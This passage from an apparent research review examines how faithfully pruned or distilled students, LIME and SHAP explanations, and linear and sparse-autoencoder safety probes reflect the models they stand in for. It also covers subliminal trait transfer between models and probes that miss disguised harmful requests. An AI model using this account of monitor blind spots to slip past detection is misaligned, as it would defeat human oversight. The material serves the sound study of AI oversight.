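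Part of the pattern may come from the performance measure, average precision, which reflects how well a network ranks images with a disease above images without it. A network that ranks at random scores roughly the share of images that have the label, which in the X-ray test set is 38% for "no finding" and 0.26% for the rarest class. Suppose a common class starts at 0.60 and a rare one at 0.10, and the pruned network ranks at random. The common class falls to 0.38, a loss of 37%, while the rare class falls almost to zero, a loss of 97%. Pruning would therefore appear to harm the rare class most, even though the network had lost all ability to recognise either class.

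This problem is worst under heavy pruning, where some of the networks had nearly stopped working. Khalid and colleagues chose average precision because it is more sensitive than AUROC to performance on rare classes. But AUROC is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses at random, however rare the class, so reporting both would have shown how much of the pattern is due to the choice of metric.

Khalid and colleagues also compared heat maps of the pixels that mattered most to the pruned and unpruned networks' decisions, measuring how much the top 20% of pixels overlapped. The overlap fell as they removed more weights, but it was not consistently lower for rare diseases. This is the study's only direct measure of fidelity to the original network, since average precision measures accuracy. But it is a weak test for rare diseases, because it used 500 images from each collection, in natural proportions,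 so the rarest X-ray class would have had only one or two.

### Why students disagree with teachers they could match

A distilled student is closer than a pruned network to what an overseer might study in place of the full model. To rule out small size, the main reason one might expect a student to be unfaithful, Stanton and colleagues gave the student exactly the same design as its teacher, so that the teacher's own weights would have made it a perfect copy.

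Copying worked for a small network that read handwritten digits, where the student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. It worked much worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Even with the largest set of transfer data, which included synthetic images, the student agreed with its teacher on fewer than 80% of test images.

Adding transfer data raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. With little transfer data, the student was more accurate than its teacher because it corrected more of the teacher's answers than it spoiled (b was larger than a, in the notation above). As the student became more faithful, a and b both shrank, and so did its advantage, since a perfect copy can only be as accurate as the original. When the teacher was instead a group of three networks, which was more accurate than any single student, adding transfer data slightly raised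 accuracy as well as agreement.

Stanton and colleagues considered two explanations for why agreement stayed so low. The transfer data might have been too narrow to show the student how its teacher behaves on other inputs, or training might have failed to make the student match its teacher even on the transfer data. They found more evidence for the second. With 50,000 synthetic images added, the student agreed with its teacher on only 95% of the images it had trained on. When they rotated, flipped and recoloured the training images, this figure fell to about 60%.

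Much longer training helped only a little. In an experiment with a smaller network, 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images from 79% to 83%. Stanton and colleagues then started the student part of the way towards the solution, with weights

θ = λ · θₜ + (1 − λ) · θᵣ

where θₜ is the teacher's final weights and θᵣ a set of random ones. With λ at 0.25 or below, the student still ended up disagreeing with its teacher often. With λ at 0.375, it reached nearly 100% agreement. A faithful student therefore existed, but ordinary training could not find it from far away.

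This is a cause of infidelity beyond those that theory predicts, which are lack of capacity and gaps in data, and it affects common inputs as well as rare ones. Stanton and colleagues did not report whether the disagreements fell mostly on unusual images. They found that a teacher's own students often agreed with it barely more than an unrelated teacher's students did, so much of the agreement came from both networks being right.

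### Later tests of fidelity

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much data the student received and came to a more favourable view of distillation. When a CIFAR-100 student had a tenth of its teacher's training data, learning from the teacher's probabilities instead of the true labels raised its accuracy from 35% to 61%. With all the data, the gain was only 2 points.

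These gains correlated closely with how much more often the distilled student agreed with its teacher than a student trained on labels did. Lanzillotta and colleagues therefore partly revise the earlier conclusion. Most of the benefit of distillation seems to come with copying the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%. The two studies are compatible, because imitation can help a student a lot when data is scarce, but a student with plenty of data can do well without it.

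A distilled language model's accuracy is a poor guide to its fidelity to its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models with up to 14 billion parameters into students with 0.5 to 7 billion. They tested the students on 19 sets of tasks and, where answers could be compared exactly, measured how often student and teacher agreed.

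On six sets of maths problems, the students that agreed most with their teachers were not the most accurate. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was negative on all six sets and significant on two (−0.63 and −0.37). On commonsense questions there was no significant relationship. An overseer therefore cannot choose the most faithful student by picking the one with the best test score. Agreement could still be high. On one set of simple arithmetic problems, small students gave the same answer as a large teacher up to 94.5% of the time.

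Ramesh and colleagues compared the written reasoning of students and teachers, and found that how similar it was did not predict accuracy either. They conclude that distillation may pass on the ability to solve a task without the teacher's way of solving it. Their main measure counts shared words and phrases, so it would give a low score to a student that reasoned identically in different words. A second measure, which compares meaning, gave nearly the same ranking, but it too is applied to the texts and not to the computations behind them.

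### Safety-relevant differences

An overseer needs to know which behaviours change in distillation, not just how many. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers usually report how much of a teacher's score the student keeps and seldom what else it has lost. He proposes measuring each important capability separately, on inputs chosen to test it:

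Δ = average over x in D of d(φ(T, x), φ(S, x))

This measures how far the student S departs from its teacher T on D, a set of difficult inputs for that capability. φ is the behaviour of interest, such as whether the model refuses a request, and d measures how far the two models differ.

Wang's most striking example is MetaCompress, a test of distilled models that work with computer code. It changes programs in ways that should not affect their behaviour, then compares how student and teacher respond. Wang reports that it found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy had missed, and performance drops under deliberate attack that were up to 285% greater. These figures are maximums from inputs designed to expose differences, so they are better evidence that accuracy can hide large disagreements than that such disagreements are common.

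He also lists changes in a model's refusal boundary, the line between requests it answers and requests it declines. A student could copy the wording of its teacher's refusals and still refuse the wrong requests. One study he cites, *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, found that distillation intended to prevent jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) made a model less safe.

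A student model that people use directly has a serious fault if it refuses different requests from its teacher. This difference supports the strongest concern about proxies only if the student also matches its teacher less closely on dangerous requests than on harmless ones that require an equally fine distinction.

Wang acknowledges that some differences are improvements, since a student may correct its teacher's overconfidence or needless refusals. But these corrections are still errors when the student is used as a proxy for the teacher. A student that answers safely where its teacher does not makes the teacher look safer than it is, much as simplified attention made the original model look better in the bracket-matching experiments.

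### When students copy their teachers' faults

Evidence also suggests that students pick up their teachers' mistakes particularly well. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 models and measured how distillation changed agreement with the teacher, separately for inputs the teacher got right and inputs it got wrong. They compared each student with networks trained without the teacher, including some that learned from a uniform distribution instead of the teacher's probabilities.

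The effect was largest in a small language model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare's text. Distillation raised the student's agreement with its teacher by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by about 2 points where it was right. When the student was half as wide as its teacher, the largest increases were 6.3 and 1.9 points, respectively.

The training objective helps to explain the difference. If α is the weight on the teacher and y is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other, training pushes the student's probability for each answer towards

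(1 − α) · y + α · pₜ

where pₜ is the teacher's probability. Suppose that α is 0.9. If the teacher gives 99% to the correct answer, the target is 99.1%, so the teacher adds almost nothing to the label. If the teacher gives 60% to a wrong answer, the target for that answer is 54% instead of zero. The teacher therefore has most influence where it departs from the labels. The control networks also tended to find the right answers by themselves, which left less room for agreement to increase there.

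"Disproportionately" here refers to the increases in agreement, and does not mean that students agreed with their teachers more often on wrong answers than on right ones. In several image experiments, distillation hardly changed agreement of either kind. A teacher that fitted its training labels almost perfectly had little to pass on, while one trained on heavily altered images passed on many more of its errors. Smaller students also copied fewer errors. When Mason-Williams and colleagues increased a student's width from 10% of the teacher's to 100%, the gain in agreement on right answers grew about 2.4 times and the gain on wrong answers more than five times. This is a problem for using students as low-compute proxies, because the smallest ones reveal the least about their teachers' mistakes.

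Mason-Williams and colleagues also planted an error in a teacher by training it on text in which every "the" was changed to "tha", then trained students on its predictions. The table shows how often each model completed "th" as "the" or "tha" on ordinary prompts.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Altered teacher | 454 | 285 |
| Control without a teacher | 106 | 665 |
| Student, 10% weight on teacher | 106 | 676 |
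| Student, 50% weight | 199 | 583 |
| Student, 90% weight | 436 | 344 |

The controls presumably produced "tha" as the start of words like "that". The student that relied mainly on its teacher copied the error almost fully, while the one that relied mainly on labels did not copy it at all. An overseer who examined the first student would have discovered the teacher's fault. But "the" is among the most common words in English, so the transfer data contained many examples of the error. The experiment does not show that a fault that appears only on a rare trigger would pass to a student.

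A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits even from data that seem unrelated to them, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning. In one experiment, a language model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of the model came to prefer owls too after training on those lists. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights.

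A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that the student has weights θ₀ and the teacher has weights θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's weights by

η · JᵀJΔ

where η is the step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ. The result is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. So whatever the input is about, training on it never pushes the student away from the teacher to first order, and usually draws it closer. The step can therefore also bring the student closer to the teacher on subjects that the data never mention.

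Stanton and colleagues found no benefit from starting students at the same random weights as their teacher. These students agreed with their teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started elsewhere. The calculation does not apply to this case because the teachers' weights had moved far from their starting values during training, making Δ large. Starting the student near the teacher's final weights did help. A language model with a newly acquired trait is usually close to the original model it came from, so a copy of the original makes an unusually good student.

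### Inspecting a student to learn about its teacher

Finding a fault in a student is stronger evidence about the teacher than not finding it. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the teacher has a certain fault. Suppose also that the fault would pass to the student half the time, and that 5% of students would show it even if the teacher did not have it. Finding the fault in the student raises the chance that the teacher has it to 53%, while not finding it lowers that chance only to 5.5%.

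The overseer can estimate the 5% by testing students of unrelated teachers, the control that Stanton and colleagues used for agreement. The chance that a fault passes to the student is harder to estimate because it depends on the fault. It should be higher if the fault appears often in the transfer data, if training relies heavily on the teacher's probabilities, or if the student begins as a copy of the model the teacher came from. A smaller student cannot begin that way because its weights do not correspond one for one to the teacher's, so the overseer has to give up either the compute saved by using a smaller one or the shared starting point.

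Looking inside a student is a riskier way to learn about its teacher than testing the student's answers. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. In image classification, distilled students resembled their teachers more by this measure than students trained on labels did, but in language modelling they often resembled them less. A probe or sparse autoencoder fitted to a distilled language model could therefore describe the student well and still be misleading about its teacher.

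Students may be more useful for finding inputs on which to test the teacher. Hooker and colleagues suggest using disagreement between compressed and uncompressed networks to find unusual cases for people to review, and the same approach would work with a student and its teacher. It needs no labels, so an overseer could run it on ordinary traffic. The list would include many harmless borderline cases and miss any fault the two models share. But for the inputs on the list, the overseer could read the teacher's own answers without relying on the student's fidelity.

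## Auditing local linear explanations group by group

A pruned or distilled network has one set of weights for all inputs, so training can favor common inputs over rare ones. LIME fits a new linear model for each decision it explains, and it can run the full model on as many variations of a rare input as of a common one. Its fidelity might therefore depend less on how often a kind of input occurs. Most of the evidence comes from audits that compare explanations for people of different sexes or races, because less faithful explanations for a group could lead to worse decisions for its members.

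### One explanation in numbers

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* describes a large decision tree, used as a spam filter, that gave the YouTube comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. The comment has seven words, counting the smiley. The table shows five of LIME's altered copies of it, each weighted by the share of words it keeps.

| Words kept | Probability of spam | Weight |
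|---|---|---|
| For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

Suppose that the line may use only one word. If c is 1 when a copy contains "channel!" and 0 when it does not, the line

g = 0.17 + 0.82 · c

matches all five copies exactly. The best line based on "my" has a weighted squared error of 0.33, so LIME would choose "channel!".

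All five copies contain "visit", however, so they provide no evidence about what happens without it. Suppose the filter actually gave 0.99 only to comments with both "visit" and "channel!", and 0.17 to all others. The table would look exactly the same. A larger sample would reveal the difference. If it had equal numbers of copies with both words, only "visit", only "channel!" and neither, all with equal weight, the best line using both words would be

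g = −0.035 + 0.41 · v + 0.41 · c

where v is 1 when a copy contains "visit". This line accounts for two thirds of the variation in the filter's scores (an R² of 0.67). Yet if a score above 0.5 means spam, the line and the filter give the same verdict on every copy. The line's fidelity is perfect by one measure and mediocre by the other.

### Why SHAP matches the model exactly

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also gives each feature a number and adds the numbers up. It chooses them by a different rule, which comes from game theory. A feature's Shapley value φᵢ is its average effect on the output when the features arrive one at a time, over every possible order. The values always satisfy

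f(x) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ

where φ₀ is the output with no features present. In the two-word example, whichever word arrives first adds nothing and the second adds 0.82. Each word therefore has a Shapley value of 0.41, and 0.17 + 0.41 + 0.41 is exactly 0.99.

| Words kept | Filter | LIME's line | SHAP's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.99 | 0.785 | 0.99 |
| Only "visit" | 0.17 | 0.375 | 0.58 |
| Only "channel!" | 0.17 | 0.375 | 0.58 |
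| Neither | 0.17 | −0.035 | 0.17 |

SHAP matches the model exactly on the original comment but predicts the wrong classification if either word is removed. A study that compares the explanation with the model only at the original input will therefore find SHAP perfectly faithful for every group, as long as the explanation uses all the features. This result follows from the definition of Shapley values and doesn't measure how well the explanation predicts the model's response to a change in the input.

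### One boundary for two groups

In their 2021 paper on fairness-preserving explanations, Dai and colleagues built a model with a different rule for each of two groups. It outputs yes for the minority, 27% of the data, when a feature x₁ is above 6, and for the majority when x₁ is above 5. LIME's boundary was close to 5 for both groups.

A simple calculation shows why a single boundary moves towards the majority's. Suppose that 10% of each group has values of x₁ spread evenly between 5 and 6. A boundary at t, somewhere in that range, disagrees with the model on a share of all inputs equal to

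0.1 · (0.27 · (6 − t) + 0.73 · (t − 5))

This share is smallest at t = 5, where the boundary is right for the whole majority and wrong for 10% of the minority. Overall disagreement is 2.7%, so the minority's error is as large as the E/p bound allows (2.7% / 0.27 = 10%).

But a linear explanation can represent both rules if it includes group membership. If group is 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority, the boundary x₁ + group = 6 is correct for everyone. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's preference for explanations with few features may cause the error. In this example, the minority's small size matters only when the explanation leaves out group membership.

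### Gaps between real groups

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) audited explanations on four datasets often used to study fairness. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, withholding sex and race from both models. They compared each LIME or SHAP explanation with the model only at the data of the person it explained. A group's fidelity is the share of its members for whom the explanation and the model give the same answer. The gap is the difference in fidelity between two groups, averaged over all pairs when there are more than two. The table gives the gaps for LIME in percentage points.

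| Prediction | Number of people | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Race (5 groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Race (2 groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

The gaps were smaller for logistic regression, whose scores a straight line can approximate more easily. The size of the largest gap depends heavily on the measure. On the income data, the difference between men and women was 20.6 points in accuracy but only 3.0 points in AUROC. LIME's linear models apparently ranked people in roughly the right order but put many of them on the wrong side of the 0.5 cutoff.

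The audit supports the concern that averages can hide gaps between groups. For the neural network that predicted bar exam results, LIME's overall AUROC was 0.935, but its AUROC for the worst racial group was 9.8 points lower. SHAP's gaps were zero throughout, as they must be mathematically. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, SHAP had gaps too, and LIME's grew. This is a practical problem because people usually want short explanations.

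To estimate the effect on decisions, they simulated a law school admissions officer who sees the model's predictions and explanations. In a year with 60,000 applicants, unequal explanations led to over 200 wrong decisions. The estimate is rough because two of the four rates that determine the officer's accuracy came from an experiment on beer reviews, and the researchers assumed the other two.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, compared six explanation methods on three other datasets, covering credit, school performance and reoffending. They too used a logistic regression and a small neural network, giving 36 combinations of method, model and dataset. In 56% of these, explanation quality differed significantly between groups on at least one measure. The measures were fidelity, stability under small changes to the input, consistency between repeated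 runs, and the number of important features.

Each combination had four or five tests, so about a fifth would produce at least one significant result by chance if the groups did not differ. Of the 162 tests, 30 were significant, compared with about 8 expected by chance. The excess suggests that some differences are real, but the five trials behind each test reused the same dataset, so a chance difference between the people in it could have appeared in every trial. A difference in the number of important features is also not necessarily a fault, because the model itself may use more features for one group.

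The methods differed in how often they had significant disparities across 27 tests each. Integrated gradients, which calculates importance from the slope of the model's output, had them in nine tests (33.3%), SHAP in eight (29.6%) and plain gradients in six (22.2%). LIME and SmoothGrad (a gradient method that averages over noisy copies of the input) each had them in three (11.1%), and MAPLE, another local linear method, in one (3.7%).

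Dai and colleagues measured fidelity differently, in a way that allowed SHAP to have gaps between groups. For both neural networks and logistic regression, they added a little noise to every feature except the five the explanation ranked highest, and measured how far the model's output moved. A large movement means the explanation missed something important. By this measure, SHAP's fidelity differed significantly between groups in three of six settings, and LIME's in one. The two audits therefore give opposite impressions of which method's fidelity is more equal across groups.

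### Is rarity the cause?

The largest gap in the audit by Balagopalan and colleagues was at the expense of the majority. In the income data, the worse-explained sex was 6.9 points below the overall average and 20.6 points below the other sex. If q is the worse-explained group's share of the data, then

6.9 = (1 − q) · 20.6

so q is about 0.67. Men make up about two thirds of that dataset, so LIME was less faithful for men. A likely reason is that the network predicted high incomes more often for men, which probably put more of them near the 0.5 threshold, where a small error changes the answer.

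Balagopalan and colleagues also tested explainers that fit one simple model to a whole dataset. The minority had the lowest fidelity in only 6 of 16 cases, even though a small group contributes little to such a fit and should therefore fare worse than it does with LIME. The majority had the lowest fidelity in 7 cases. In the other 3, all involving law students, the group with the lowest fidelity was neither the majority nor the designated minority.

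In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues simulated 20,000 people in two equal-sized groups and changed one thing at a time to separate the possible causes. They reduced one group's share of the training data to as little as 5%, removed part of that group's input range from the training data, changed how its inputs related to the outcome, or withheld a relevant variable from the model. The table gives the largest gap between groups in LIME's fidelity to a neural network.

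| What Mhasawade and colleagues changed | Largest gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Relation between inputs and outcome | 27.6 |
| Range of inputs in the training data | 4.5 |
| Number of people from one group | 1.6 |
| A relevant variable missing | 1.6 |

The gap of 27.6 points arose when a higher value of one input made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other. The model was not given group membership, but the other inputs predicted it fairly well. The model may have learned to respond to that input in opposite directions for the two groups, which LIME's linear approximation could not capture. When the model was given group membership, the gap was 5.9 points. A small sample from a group had little effect, probably because it limits what the model can learn about the group but not how often LIME can run the model on variations of a member's data.

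The results on real data were less clear. When Mhasawade and colleagues increased men's share of the training data from the income dataset from 5% to 50%, the neural network's gap changed by less than one point. With equal numbers of men and women, the gap was still 6.7 to 7.8 points, depending on whether the network received each person's sex. Limiting the working hours of the men in the training data raised the gap in one version of the network and lowered it in the other.

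An unusual individual may still be a problem for LIME, whatever the size of their group. For data in tables, LIME changes the values in each column instead of deleting words. *LIME* points out that the software draws the new values around the column's average, not around the person's own value. It then gives more weight to artificial people who are closer to the real one. Suppose that each column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the person's value is x and the weights shrink as exp(−distance²/σ²), the weighted artificial values have their centre at

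2x / (σ² + 2)

The software's default for σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With eight columns, σ² is 4.5, so LIME fits the line mainly to artificial people centred on 0.31x, less than a third of the way from the average to the real person. If the model behaves differently further from the average, the line will not capture that. Sorting people by their distance from the average, rather than by sex or race, would test for this.

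Groups defined by sex or race are also poor substitutes for the rare inputs that worry an overseer, because the E/p bound is much looser for a group that makes up 0.5% of the data than for one that makes up a third. The models in these audits are small classifiers with a few dozen inputs and at most a few layers. They are useful for studying why fidelity is unequal, but a large language model could respond to its inputs in far more complicated ways.

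### Rebalancing and robust fitting

Balagopalan and colleagues trained the models that LIME was explaining on equal numbers of examples from each group, which should have closed the gaps if a shortage of examples caused them. For the neural networks, the gap fell from 12.2 to 6.7 points among law students but only from 20.6 to 19.1 on income. It rose from 2.4 to 4.6 points on reoffending and from 1.4 to 2.2 in intensive care. Rebalancing the data used to fit decision-tree explanations did not help on most datasets.

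They also tested a robust version of LIME that fits a line, finds the altered copies where the line's predictions differ from the model's, gives those copies more weight, and fits again. This method, called Just Train Twice, requires no group labels. It reduced the AUROC gap for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but gaps of one to two points remained in some cases. Reweighting can move the line closer to the copies it got wrong, but the explanation is still linear and cannot follow curves in the model's output.

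Changing the full model had a larger effect in one case. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained the law school network to make its rate of positive predictions more equal across races, the accuracy gap of a decision-tree explanation fell from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but its AUROC gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points.

### Language models and recent evidence

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) extended these audits to language models with up to 355 million parameters. Many of their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in gender, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "He" and "his". They tested six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, for faithfulness, complexity and stability. In one test of faithfulness, they removed the words an explanation marked as important and measured how far the model's confidence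 fell.

The difference between genders was significant in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, and in 54.8% it was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. Three of the four datasets contained equal numbers of male and female sentences, so rarity in the test data cannot explain most of these differences. Significant differences were also common in models the researchers trained from scratch on balanced data.

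The high percentages are partly due to the choice of task. In two of the datasets, the model had to identify gender, so "male" and "female" were also the two possible answers, and any difference in how the model processes those answers would appear as a disparity between groups. In the reoffending dataset, where gender mattered less to the answer, two of the faithfulness measures differed significantly between men and women in fewer than 40% of runs, compared with over 95% in the gender-identification tasks. This was the only dataset with unequal groups (1,175 women and 4,997 men), so disparities on these two measures were less common where one group was a minority.

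Some evidence points in the other direction. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2020 study of healthcare predictions in which SHAP and LIME were significantly less faithful and less stable for minority patients. But little recent work measures the fidelity of local explanations on rare inputs specifically, and even less does so for large language models.

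Low fidelity also occurs in ordinary cases. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP on tabular data. LIME's linear models had a median R² of 0.545 on the weighted, altered copies of the input they were fitted to, and 20.3% had an R² below 0.5. An overseer can calculate this score for each explanation and set aside those that fit badly, without knowing in advance which groups are at risk. But a developer can deliberately make such explanations misleading, so an overseer should be careful about relying on explanations the developer supplies.

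For large language models, computation is another obstacle, because every altered copy requires another run of the model. *Focus-LIME* (2026) adapts the method to long documents and uses a proxy to help choose which altered copies to test. This is meant to improve fidelity without increasing the total computation.

Language models can also explain their answers in words. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether these explanations help an observer predict the model's answer to a slightly different question, and finds that they do. The same test would be useful for LIME and SHAP on rare inputs, because it measures whether an explanation predicts the model's output when the input changes slightly. Checking SHAP at the original input can't show this, because its explanation is guaranteed to match the model's output exactly there.

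## Testing safety probes on unfamiliar inputs

To measure a linear probe's fidelity gap, researchers train the probe on one collection of prompts or lies and test it on held-back examples from the same collection. They then test it, unchanged, on a different kind of collection. According to the theory of unconstrained directions, the score on the second collection may be lower because new examples can move activations in ways that the training data never tested. The theory does not predict the size of the drop, which in published experiments ranges from about 0.001 in AUROC to near-total failure.

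### Harmful requests in new disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this design in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025) to compare ordinary linear probes with probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The probes had to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model would refuse them. The team expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should pick up fewer accidental patterns from its training data.

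Smith and colleagues built 4,046 training examples from harmful requests in a public collection called HarmBench and harmless ones in another called Alpaca. They disguised some of the harmful requests in four ways meant to get past a model's refusals. They also turned harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking the model only to count the words in it, so alarming vocabulary alone did not show that a request was harmful. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from different collections and included innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake. These examples used two disguises and two harmless transformations that did not appear in training.

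The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe did nearly as well as the ordinary one on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

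Smith and colleagues also tested how much information an SAE's reconstructions preserve. They trained one probe on the model's activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. The table shows how much worse the probe trained on reconstructions performed.

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
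| After further training on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Smith and colleagues give no unit for these figures, but they report the ordinary probe's results as AUROCs, so these are presumably differences in AUROC. On familiar test data, a loss of 0.0018 means the probe ranks a harmless request above a harmful one in about 2 more pairs per 1,000. On unfamiliar data, it does so in 48 more pairs per 1,000. An overseer who had run only the familiar test would have concluded that the reconstruction kept almost all the information relevant to harmful intent.

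Smith and colleagues take the loss as a sign that the SAE discards relevant information. The reconstructions of unfamiliar requests may instead still contain the information, but in a direction that a probe trained on familiar requests did not learn to use. Training a probe on reconstructions of unfamiliar requests would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment also does not show that SAEs lose more information about harm than about other properties. Testing this would require a comparison with a neutral property, such as a request's topic, on equally unfamiliar prompts.

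The ordinary probe's near-perfect score was partly due to careful data preparation. When the team checked which SAE latents best separated the two training datasets, they found one that responded to question marks. Alpaca, the harmless dataset, included questions, but every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team evened out such formatting differences before training the final probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the ordinary probe's better result, although Smith and colleagues think simpler methods could have found the same fault.

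### The dispute over sparse probes

This result was one of several that led the team to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probing does not test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even if an SAE split every activation into understandable concepts with nothing missing, a probe on a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If they don't, the result shows a limitation of interpretability in general rather than of SAEs. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people draw on their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use.

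A member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing result was only one reason for the change of course, along with failures on other tasks and known faults of SAEs, such as missing features. He still saw the result as evidence against SAEs. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Either harmful intent is not a concept that the model uses, or the SAEs were not good enough to isolate it.

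Marks's objection is much weaker against the result on reconstructions. A perfect SAE would return every activation unchanged, so a probe trained on its output would be identical to the ordinary probe. The loss of 0.048 is therefore evidence of a shortcoming in the SAE, whether or not sparse probes are a good idea.

Another commenter pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the labels. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then score worse than a probe trained on the labels. The commenter suggested using the SAE's latents to predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse. Unlike the published test, which measured agreement with people, this would measure fidelity to the full model.

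### Sparse autoencoder probes on other tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, using 113 yes-or-no tasks. It tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary kinds of probe improved results when the method that did best on validation data was chosen. On average, adding them gave no benefit, whether training examples were plentiful or scarce. They also gave no average benefit when only 5% of the examples belonged to one class, which is closer to an overseer's situation.

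Eight tasks used altered test data, such as translated text or changed names. SAE probes often lost more accuracy than ordinary ones. One task was to tell whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A latent with the description "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. An overseer who trusted the description would have expected the latent to work in any language.

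Kantamneni and colleagues considered two reasons for such failures. A probe might rely on latents unrelated to the task, or the relevant latents might be too narrow. To check, they had a language model rank the latents by relevance and kept only the most relevant. This raised AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen when the data changed. Irrelevant latents were therefore not the main cause of the failures.

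SAEs did have an advantage when the labels were wrong. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE latent matched the corrected labels considerably more often than an ordinary probe. The SAE had learned this latent without labels, so the labelling errors had not shaped it.

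The results are also mixed for a more abstract concept. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a model had enough information to answer a question. On the passages used for training, an ordinary probe was about 90% accurate and the best latents about 80%. Both were unreliable on other kinds of question, though both did well on equations with a missing value. Some latents also did well on questions about celebrities, where the ordinary probe did badly, but those latents did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions.

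Heindrich and colleagues then searched an SAE from an earlier layer and found good latents for several of the unfamiliar datasets, but these were not the latents that looked best on the training passages. Combining several latents improved accuracy on familiar questions but not on unfamiliar ones. This SAE contained useful latents, but it was hard to tell which to use without examples of the new kind of question.

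The better method for unfamiliar inputs can also depend on the full model. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested detectors of malicious prompts on datasets that were not used to train them. With Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.912 and an SAE probe 0.838. With Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was more accurate, at 76.2% compared with 68.3% for the ordinary probe.

### Surface cues

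An experiment on harmful requests similar to DeepMind's had nearly the opposite result. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on Alpaca's harmless requests and one of two collections of harmful ones. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-back examples from the same collections, but they caught at most 43% of unfamiliar harmful requests from the HarmBench and AdvBench collections. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on the ForbiddenQuestions collection caught none of the HarmBench requests.

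One possible reason, suggested by that collection's name, is that most of its harmful examples were questions, while most of Alpaca's harmless ones were instructions. A probe could then learn that instructions are harmless. HarmBench's harmful requests are phrased as instructions, as the DeepMind team noticed, so such a probe would classify them all as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this cue separately, but they tested whether their probes depended on phrasing.

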